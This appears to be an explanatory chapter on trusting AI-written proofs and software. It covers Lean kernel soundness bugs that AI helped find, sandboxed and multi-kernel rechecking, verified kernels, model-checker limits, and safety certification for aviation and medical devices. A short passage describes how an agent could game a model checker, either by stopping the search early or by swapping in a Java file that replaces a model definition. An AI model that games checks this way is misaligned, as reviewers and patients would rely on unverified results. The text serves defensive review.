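People working with Claude found seven ways to produce a false proof in Rocq. Tristan Stérin cautioned that the search in Rocq had better expert hints than the search in Lean, so the number doesn't show that Rocq is less reliable than Lean.

The best-known fault was in Lean. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe the conjecture is true. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it.

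De Moura's account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel skipped a type check on some arguments of nested inductive types, which are types defined using containers of themselves, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. Nanoda made that check, but the old version failed to check a name elsewhere, and the disproof exploited both faults. Nanoda's developers had fixed their fault a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Kiran Gopinathan, who also tested lean-zip, reduced the disproof to its core and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

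A wider search followed, and de Moura published a second account on 24 August. Lean's August release notes (2026) list five definite soundness bugs, including the Collatz one. Two of the five could get past comparator, the tool Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to a false proof, found with the company's internal models. According to Lean's September notes (2026), all three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to someone checking proofs they didn't write.

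These are the faults with the fullest public descriptions:

| Fixed in 2026 | Class of fault | Repair | What would have caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel let stray variables into one kind of definition | Added the missing check | Checking in a separate process |
| 28 July (Collatz) | Kernel skipped a type check in nested inductive types | Added the missing check | An up-to-date nanoda |
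| September | Remembered answers about equality depended on the order of earlier questions | Simpler memory of past answers | Nanoda |
| September | A test for whether something is a proposition answered "no" when it should have rejected the input | Reject the input | Probably lean4lean, another independent kernel, but not nanoda |
| September | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Counter stops at its limit | A kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |
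| September | A compiled string function disagreed with its mathematical definition | Corrected the function | Reading the proof's list of assumptions |

AI helped to find all six. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's notes on that release (2026). The last was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which is fast but adds the compiler to the trusted base. The command that lists a theorem's assumptions shows an extra entry for any such proof, so anybody who ran it on the false proof would have seen something unusual.

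None of these reports describes an AI that got people to accept a false proof when they had asked for an honest one. But the reports do weaken the argument that a small kernel is trustworthy because people can read it. Lean's main kernel is short enough for a determined person to read, yet several missing checks went undetected until AI models looked for them.

### Checking in a separate process

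A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, which is how users write their own tactics. A malicious program of this kind can also tamper with the prover itself. Hulin's fault created no new danger because it worked only for a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already tamper with the prover more directly.

The remedy is to separate writing the proof from checking it. The tool lean4checker reads the compiled proof files and runs the kernel on them again. This catches theorems that a program added to Lean's records without having them checked. But according to Lean's manual, the tool doesn't validate the format of the files, so an attacker could craft a malformed file that makes it give a wrong result. Lean's *Comparator* is stricter. It builds the untrusted proof inside a sandbox, exports the result as plain data and passes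 the data to a kernel that the untrusted code had no access to.

Since October, a single command, `lake check`, has been able to export and recheck a whole project inside a sandbox. Any company that accepts proofs from an AI agent should do at least this much. But the command doesn't help if the kernel's reasoning is faulty. According to Lean's notes on the Collatz fault, a false proof could exploit that fault even under comparator.

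### Several kernels

A false proof that fools one kernel will usually fail in another written by different people. The cases above mostly support this, with some exceptions. Nanoda accepted one of the false proofs from OpenAI's tests. Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because its treatment of inductive types was copied from the official kernel. Kumar's disproof needed two separate faults, and both were present, so anyone who relies on a second kernel has to keep it up to date.

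The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for independent kernels, is meant to expose such faults early. Its maintainers particularly want more examples that a kernel should reject. A kernel that accepted everything would pass any test suite containing only valid proofs.

### Con-leche and con-ron

A stronger defence is to prove that the kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two kernels that come with Lean from version 4.35, released in October. The AI model Claude wrote the first, con-leche, in Lean and wrote the proof that it is consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean.

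The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. "Model" here has its meaning from logic, not the simplified description of a system that TLC explores. Roughly, the model assigns a set to every statement, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. The model assigns the empty set to a contradiction, and the empty set has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction.

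This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, such as the missing checks in the official kernel. It also doesn't slow the checker down. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof still assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts. It also assumes that Lean's compiler and runtime turn con-leche into a program that does what its source code says. This assumption deserves more suspicion, because the overflowing counter and the fault that Gopinathan's tests of lean-zip exposed were both in the runtime. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. A false proof that exploited a bug in Lean's runtime would probably fail in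 con-ron, because Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same bug. Con-ron adds the assumptions that Aeneas and the Rust compiler work correctly.

The last assumption looks circular because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. If that kernel had a fault, it might have accepted a bad proof about its replacement.

Some such dependence is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system as powerful as these can prove its own consistency. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, by John Harrison, who wrote the prover HOL Light, presents two partial solutions. Harrison proved that HOL Light's logic is consistent using one extra axiom about sets. He also proved, in the ordinary system, that a slightly weaker version of the logic is consistent, one without the axiom that infinite sets exist. He considers the second result a real reassurance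 because nearly all past bugs in provers of this family came from mistakes in renaming variables, which lead to a contradiction with or without infinite sets. He concedes that a fault in HOL Light could undermine its proofs about itself.

The same reasoning applies to con-leche. The circularity would do harm only if the official kernel contained a fault that the consistency proof happened to depend on, and a user can make that less likely by checking the proof with nanoda as well. The command `lake check --paranoid` cross-checks any project with the official kernel, the four others, and a build of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

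The size of the proofs may be the bigger obstacle. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million, and at least one other project has more than 50 million. De Moura says that the current way of exporting proofs to outside kernels doesn't scale to projects this large. Machine-code proofs are also becoming this large. For example, Claude's proofs about open-source libraries contain 180 million lines of Rocq.

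### Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the Collatz affair. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he asks why provers like Lean put so many features in the kernel. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

A list is an inductive type because it is either empty or an entry followed by a shorter list. In Lean, the user states this definition, and the kernel checks that it makes sense and generates the rules for reasoning about lists, including induction. The kernel code that does this has to handle nested types and other complications, and a mistake in it, such as the Collatz fault, can make a contradiction provable.

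Isabelle's kernel has no such code. When a user defines lists, a program outside the kernel builds them from simpler objects that already exist, then proves the induction rule as an ordinary theorem. If the program has a bug, the construction fails or the kernel rejects a step, so no false theorem results. This protection comes from the LCF design, whose history Paulson tells in *50 years of proof assistants*.

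The argument is persuasive, since code outside the kernel cannot cause a soundness bug in a design like Isabelle's, but the design has drawbacks. Building everything from simple parts takes a lot of work, whereas Lean and Rocq can run recursive functions inside the kernel, which makes some proofs much shorter. Isabelle also normally keeps no proof term for a second checker to examine. Lean's kernel is more complicated, but its users can compare results from five kernels. Either approach is probably good enough against a careless AI. Against one that actively searches for faults, it would be better to have both a simple kernel and several kernels to compare. Lean's developers are trying to simplify their kernel and are also adding new ones.

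### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on Xena, a formal mathematics blog by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, sets out four questions to ask about an AI-generated proof. They apply equally well to a proof about software.

The first question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it without exploiting a bug. Of about 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily have assumed so.

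A short statement can also rest on long definitions. The statement of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The software equivalent is the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that the Signal proof depends on.

The second question is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also worked in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

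The other two questions are whether the code proves exactly the intended statement and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies all four questions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude. The formal statement uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and comparator confirmed that it proves that statement. Every kernel accepted the proof, and nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads to check it. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

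Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof has about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. Confidence in it comes entirely from checks like these. A buyer of verified software should ask for the same evidence. The first question will usually be the hardest, because few programs have a specification that other people wrote and reviewed years earlier.

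### When TLC or Alloy finds nothing

A counterexample from a model checker requires almost no trust in the checker. In TLC's four-step trace for the original ticket shop, anyone can confirm that the first state satisfies `Init`, that each step is a legal `Check` or `Buy`, and that the last state has two sales and one seat. If so, the design is faulty, even if TLC found the trace by accident. An engineer can also replay the steps in the real program, as Specula does.

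When TLC reports no error, the result covers every state but gives the user nothing to replay. Trusting it means trusting that TLC interpreted the model correctly, worked out every possible next step and recognised every new state. TLC has no small kernel to check that work, and running it again would repeat any bug in its code.

There is also the small risk that two states share a fingerprint and TLC skips one of them. With *n* states and 64-bit fingerprints that behave like random numbers, the expected number of shared fingerprints is roughly

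> *n*<sup>2</sup> / 2<sup>65</sup>

For the 393 million states of CometBFT's module, the expected number of clashes is about 0.004, so the chance of at least one is 0.4%. For the 3.5 billion states of the original ticket shop with twenty clients, the expected number is about 0.33 and the chance is 28%. A clash hides an error only if the search needed the skipped state to reach it, which is much less likely. TLC prints an estimate of the chance of a clash after each run, and it is very unlikely to skip the same state again in a second run with a different fingerprint function.

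In principle, a finite search can produce evidence that others can check. The locked shop with two clients and one seat has five states: nobody has checked, A has checked, B has checked, A has bought, and B has bought. A reader can confirm the result by checking that the list includes the starting state, that every legal step from a listed state leads to another listed state, and that none of the five oversells. The list is then an inductive invariant, and it doesn't matter how TLC found it. A user can have TLC write its states to a file and check them with a separate program, but for a model with hundreds of millions of states, that check takes about as much work as the search.

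Alloy users have to trust the translation from relations to true-or-false variables, the method for skipping cases that differ only in names, and the SAT solver. A mistake in any of these could make Alloy miss the only counterexample.

### Solvers that show their work

The solver is the easiest of these to check. When a SAT solver finds that a formula has no solution, many solvers can write a *certificate*, a list of deductions that ends in a contradiction. The repaired file-sharing service gives a small example. Suppose B has access but cannot trace it to the owner. Using the earlier abbreviations, in which AB means that A has shared with B:

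1. OB or AB (B has access)
2. not OB (the owner has not shared with B)
3. not OA or not AB (B cannot trace access through A)
4. not AB or OA or OB (under the repaired rule, A's share with B survives only if the owner has shared with A or B)

The certificate then reads:

5. AB, from 1 and 2
6. not OA, from 3 and 5
7. OB, from 4, 5 and 6
8. a contradiction, from 2 and 7

A simple program can check each line of a solver's certificate without knowing how the solver found it. For example, Lean's `bv_decide` tactic hands a problem about bits to an outside SAT solver, then checks the solver's certificate in Lean using verified algorithms, according to Lean's notes on version 4.12. But certificates can be enormous. Marijn Heule's 2016 solution of a problem about Pythagorean triples produced a 200-terabyte proof, according to MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy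 math problem?* (2021).

For Alloy, a certificate would show that the solver's formula has no solution, but not that the formula means the same as the model. The translation from model to formula would still need its own proof or a second implementation.

SMT solvers are harder to check because they combine several kinds of reasoning. The solver cvc5 can record its steps in enough detail for Lean to rebuild the proof, and Veil offers this as its slower setting. Dafny, Verus and Apalache normally accept Z3's answer without checking a certificate. A fault in Z3 could therefore make these tools accept an incorrect AI-written program, as a kernel fault could in Lean.

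The AI bug hunts described above targeted Rocq and Lean, so the lack of similar reports about TLC or Alloy is little evidence that they are sound. An agent can also get a clean report from a model checker more easily than by exploiting a bug, for example by using a setting that stops the search early or a Java file that replaces one of the model's definitions when TLC runs. A reviewer can rule these out by running the model on a separate machine with settings that the agent cannot change. For an important design, checking the same model with both TLC and Apalache is also worthwhile, because TLC visits states while Apalache solves formulas, so a single bug is unlikely to affect both.

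## What the evidence is worth in regulated industries

A company that wants to sell an aircraft or a medical device has to satisfy a regulator about its software. It needs requirements traceable through the design and the code, evidence that the software meets each one, and reasons to trust the tools that produced the evidence. A machine-checked proof can be excellent evidence that code meets a requirement, but the company still has to show where the requirement came from and why the checker can be trusted.

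In *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), Cofer, of the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, describes certification as convincing the authority that the company has taken every required step. Cofer jokes that the test results come "almost incidentally", after the company has explained why its tools and tests were good enough.

### What a proof can replace in aviation

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure has no effect on safety). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as one way to comply with the rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) says that companies using the standard should satisfy every objective for their software's level. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification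 as on the rest of development. They add that since the previous version, DO-178B, appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. That doesn't count any deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a bad requirement.

Under DO-178B, formal methods were only an "alternate method", and a company had to persuade the certification authority to accept them, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). The DO-333 supplement changed this in December 2011. It covers theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which computes the range of values each variable can take. The company must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that its method never accepts a false property, and justify its assumptions, such as the range of readings from a sensor.

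With DO-333, a company can use proofs in place of many of the tests that show code meets its requirements. Companies that rely on tests also have to measure *structural coverage*, meaning how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test ran may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. Since a proof doesn't run the code, the company does four other things instead:

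- It shows that the proof fully covers each requirement and that every assumption is justified.
- It shows that the requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- It shows that each output depends only on the inputs it should.
- It looks for code that no requirement calls for, by review or some other non-formal analysis.

Checking the requirements for completeness would expose the ticket shop that refuses everybody, because `sold ≤ capacity` doesn't specify when a client must get a ticket. But Moy and colleagues caution that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

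The company must still test the software on its real hardware. If the proof is about source code, the company also needs evidence that the compiler preserved the proved properties.

### Uses in aircraft and hospitals

Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. People wrote the code and the specifications. For each C function, an engineer writes preconditions and postconditions during design, and a proof tool later tries to show that the finished function meets them. The tool automates most of the proving, so it resembles Dafny more than Lean.

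Airbus still tests the assembled software, because the higher-level requirements are in ordinary language. Its engineers also analyse the compiler's output and review the source by hand for unreachable code. Moy and colleagues, who include an Airbus engineer, report that even with this extra work the proofs take less effort overall than unit tests did, particularly during maintenance.

Interactive provers have a smaller place in aviation. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes how Rockwell Collins used the ACL2 prover to verify the part of its AAMP7G processor that keeps programs separate. NASA's Langley Research Center often finds interactive proof the only usable formal method, because many of its models involve continuous quantities that it cannot simplify away.

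Cofer's main example of model checking is the software that decides what information appears on each cockpit screen. Engineers at Rockwell Collins designed it as diagrams. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes the translator that turned such diagrams into input for a model checker. The engineers checked 563 properties of five components and found 98 errors. One component had about 1.5 × 10<sup>37</sup> states, too many to visit one at a time, so the checker used formulas that represent many states at once.

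Model checking compared the design with its requirements, which companies usually do by review. Independent reviewers confirmed that each formal property matched the English requirement it came from. A program then generated the code from the diagrams, and engineers tested it in the conventional way. No AI was involved, but the same approach makes sense for AI-written designs, since the model checker finds design errors early and the tests still cover the code.

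Alloy's best-known use of this kind is in medicine. Jackson's article *Alloy* describes how a University of Washington team used the tool, together with code analysis, in a safety argument for a neutron radiotherapy machine. The team found safety-critical flaws in the new control software before the hospital started using it.

### Credit in other industries

Other standards give formal methods less room to replace tests. Several list techniques and grade how strongly each is recommended at each level of risk. A company that leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to justify the choice.

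| Standard | Credit for formal methods | Testing still needed |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50128, for railways (its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023) | Formal proof highly recommended at the two highest safety levels | Functional tests of the software |
| IEC 61508, for industrial equipment | Formal proof recommended at the middle levels and highly recommended at the highest | Functional tests at every level |
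| ISO 26262, for cars | Formal verification recommended at the two highest levels | Tests of each requirement, highly recommended at every level |
| IEC 62304, for medical device software | No specific credit; the manufacturer chooses its methods | Tests of the complete software |
| Common Criteria, for security products | Formal model of the security policy at the two highest assurance levels; formally verified design at the highest | Functional tests and attempted attacks |

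A carmaker with a complete proof still can't drop its tests. Formal methods carry more weight for particular faults, such as running out of memory or missing a deadline. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* explains that companies can show the absence of such faults by formal methods or by tests with sufficient coverage. AbsInt sells tools for the formal option, but proof has an advantage here because testers may not think to try the worst case.

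Common Criteria is unusual in requiring formal methods for its top grades. Few products need those grades, and a vendor can certify a product at a lower grade without a formal proof.

### Why the AI that writes the proof can stay unqualified

*Tool qualification* is the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for a company to depend on its output without checking it another way. Aviation has five qualification levels, and level 1 is the most demanding. A tool that generates Level A code needs level 1 if nobody verifies its output. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them, such as a proof checker, generally needs level 5. It needs level 4 if the software is Level A or B and the company uses the tool's result to skip another check.

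Today's AI models seem unlikely to reach level 1. *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, points out that AI output is probabilistic while qualification depends on predictability. It also asks whether anybody can estimate an AI tool's error rate or explain its decisions. It concludes that a person has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

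An AI that writes proofs avoids this problem because a kernel checks every proof. The company needs to qualify the kernel and the tools that prepare its input, such as a translator from Rust, but not the AI.

If nobody proves anything about AI-written code, the company has to review and test it as if a person had written it. Much of the time saved in writing may then go into review. A proof can replace review and testing as the way to show that the code meets its requirements, but people still have to approve those requirements and look for code that no requirement calls for.

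EASA (2026) accepts the general principle in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggesting that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If a company relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The paper doesn't discuss proofs, and the word "may" leaves an authority free to require qualification anyway. Verification would also hardly be independent if the same AI wrote the theorem, the proof and the script that runs the kernel.

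Formal methods tools have rarely been qualified, according to NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies*. Between 2014 and 2016, NASA paid contractors to practise qualifying real tools, including the model checkers Kind 2 and Java PathFinder. The Kind 2 team also studied having the model checker write a certificate, so that a company would need to qualify only the small program that checks the certificate.

A kernel with its own correctness proof, such as Lean's con-leche, looks like a good candidate for qualification. The company would still have to write down what it relies on the kernel to do and test that the kernel does it. TLC and Alloy have no small checker, so a company that wanted credit for a search that found no errors would have to qualify much more code. It doesn't need to qualify them if it uses them only to find errors early and still carries out all its usual checks.

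### What regulators have said about AI-written code

Regulators have said much more about AI inside products than about ordinary code that an AI wrote. EASA's June 2026 draft guidance covers AI techniques used in aviation systems, up to systems that operate with no person present. In August the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical. This concern doesn't apply in the same way to an infusion pump whose fixed code was written by an AI, because the AI plays no part when the pump runs.

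FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (February 2026) comes closer. It covers AI tools that manufacturers use in production and quality control, and recommends more checking where a failure could make a device unsafe. But it excludes the software in the device.

More specific rules are being developed. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on qualifying AI tools, and an aviation AI standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which is planned for the end of 2026. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as part of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027.

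Until those rules arrive, companies have to fit AI-written code into the existing ones. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that they can, because no code complies by itself, whoever writes it. IEC 62304 requires activities such as setting requirements, managing risk and verifying the result, and a company can do all of these for AI-written code. That seems a fair reading of the standard. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, proposes keeping the AI's algorithm and surrounding it with code that rejects bad inputs and implausible outputs. The surrounding code would not catch a wrong but plausible answer.

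*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) presents FORGE, a system intended to generate the evidence automatically. FORGE has an AI write Java and then checks the result with formal models. Wei and Zhu chose Java because AI models were trained on little Dafny, Verus or Lean code and industrial toolchains don't include those languages. They describe the evidence as relevant to DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and call it "a step toward certification".

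One of FORGE's selling points is that the developer never has to read the formal models, but someone other than the AI should. Under DO-333, the company must show that each formal property correctly expresses its requirement, which is why Rockwell Collins used independent reviewers.

### An illustrative argument for an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient at a controlled rate. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that manufacturers submit a *safety assurance case*, which consists of claims about the device, evidence for them and an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient.

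In this hypothetical example, an AI agent has written the controller for a pump that gives a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. The main claim is that the pump never gives more than a limit, *L*, in any 60 minutes.

The first draft checks its record of recent doses, gives the dose and then adds it to the record. A TLA+ model that allows the power to fail between any two steps would expose a problem:

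1. The patient presses the button, and the record shows no recent dose.
2. The pump gives a dose.
3. The battery fails before the pump records the dose.
4. The power returns, the patient presses again, and the pump gives another dose because the record is still empty.

The fix is to record each dose before giving it. If the power fails in between, the patient misses a dose, which is usually safer than getting two. The model should also allow a second press between the check and the record, which could cause the same race as in the ticket shop.

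The second part of the argument is a proof about the code that decides whether to allow a dose. Let *r* be the total recorded over the previous 60 minutes and *d* the size of the new dose. The code allows the dose only if

> *r* ≤ *L* and *d* ≤ *L* − *r*

It follows that *r* + *d* ≤ *L*. The code subtracts because *r* + *d* could overflow and then pass the check. A proof in SPARK, or in Lean after translation by Aeneas, would cover every value of *r*, *d* and *L*.

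If each dose is treated as instantaneous, this is enough to keep the total in every 60-minute period at or below *L*. When the code allowed the last dose in any such period, *r* already included all the earlier doses in that period, so the total was at most *L*. This step relies on the record being complete, the property that the TLA+ model checks.

A pump that never gives a dose would satisfy the main claim. The FDA counts under-delivery as a hazard, so the company should also prove that the code allows every dose within the limit.

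The whole argument then looks like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every dose given is in the record, despite power cuts and repeated presses | Search of a TLA+ model | The search or the model may leave out a sequence of events |
| The code allows a dose exactly when it fits within the limit | Proof about the code | The clock may run fast, so that a recent dose looks more than an hour old |
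| The real controller follows the model | Recorded runs, including deliberate power cuts | An unrecorded run may differ |
| The motor delivers the amount the controller orders | Measurements on complete pumps | Parts may wear out later |
| *L* is a safe limit, and the company has considered every serious hazard | Hazard analysis and clinical judgement | The experts may have missed something |

The AI could draft the code, the model and the proof, but people should write or approve the claims. If the pump also stored rules for many drugs and hospital wards, engineers could use an Alloy model to check that no combination leaves a patient without a limit.

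The FDA recommends testing the complete pump, including its tubing and drug container. For a variable-flow pump, this means measuring accuracy at the lowest, highest and intermediate rates, and checking the effects of temperature, pressure and the thickness of the fluid. It also recommends static analysis of all the pump's software, in which a program examines the code without running it.

The FDA's researchers are open to stronger methods than testing. On its page about infusion pump software safety research, the agency acknowledges that comprehensive system testing is currently possible only for the simplest systems. It recommends verifying a model of the pump early, and notes that software derived from the model can then be proved to conform to it. The FDA and its academic partners have also published sample safety requirements for a generic pain pump, which could serve as an independent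 starting point for an AI's specification.

### Hazards outside the proof

If the company chose *L* for adults and a nurse gives the pump to a child, the proof is still valid and the child can get an overdose. The FDA's hazard tables include many other dangers that don't depend on a fault in the code. If someone places the pump much higher than the patient, or a valve breaks, gravity can push the drug through the tube while the motor is off, and the record would show no dose. A nurse might load a drug at ten times the concentration entered into the pump, and the controller would deliver the right volume but ten times the intended dose.

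Formal tools can help with some of these hazards once somebody has thought of them. A designer can add a broken valve to a TLA+ model and check that the pump sounds an alarm, provided the pump has a sensor that can detect the fault. But NASA warns that problems in avionics often come from physically possible hardware failures that nobody anticipated, and a model checker won't add those to the model.

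Researchers working with the FDA have used the interactive prover PVS to verify the user interfaces of medical devices. Such a proof could show that a pump's screen always displays the dose the pump will give, but not that a nurse will read it. The FDA warns that users may muffle the speaker or ignore alarms that sound too often, so the manufacturer also has to watch people use the pump under realistic conditions.
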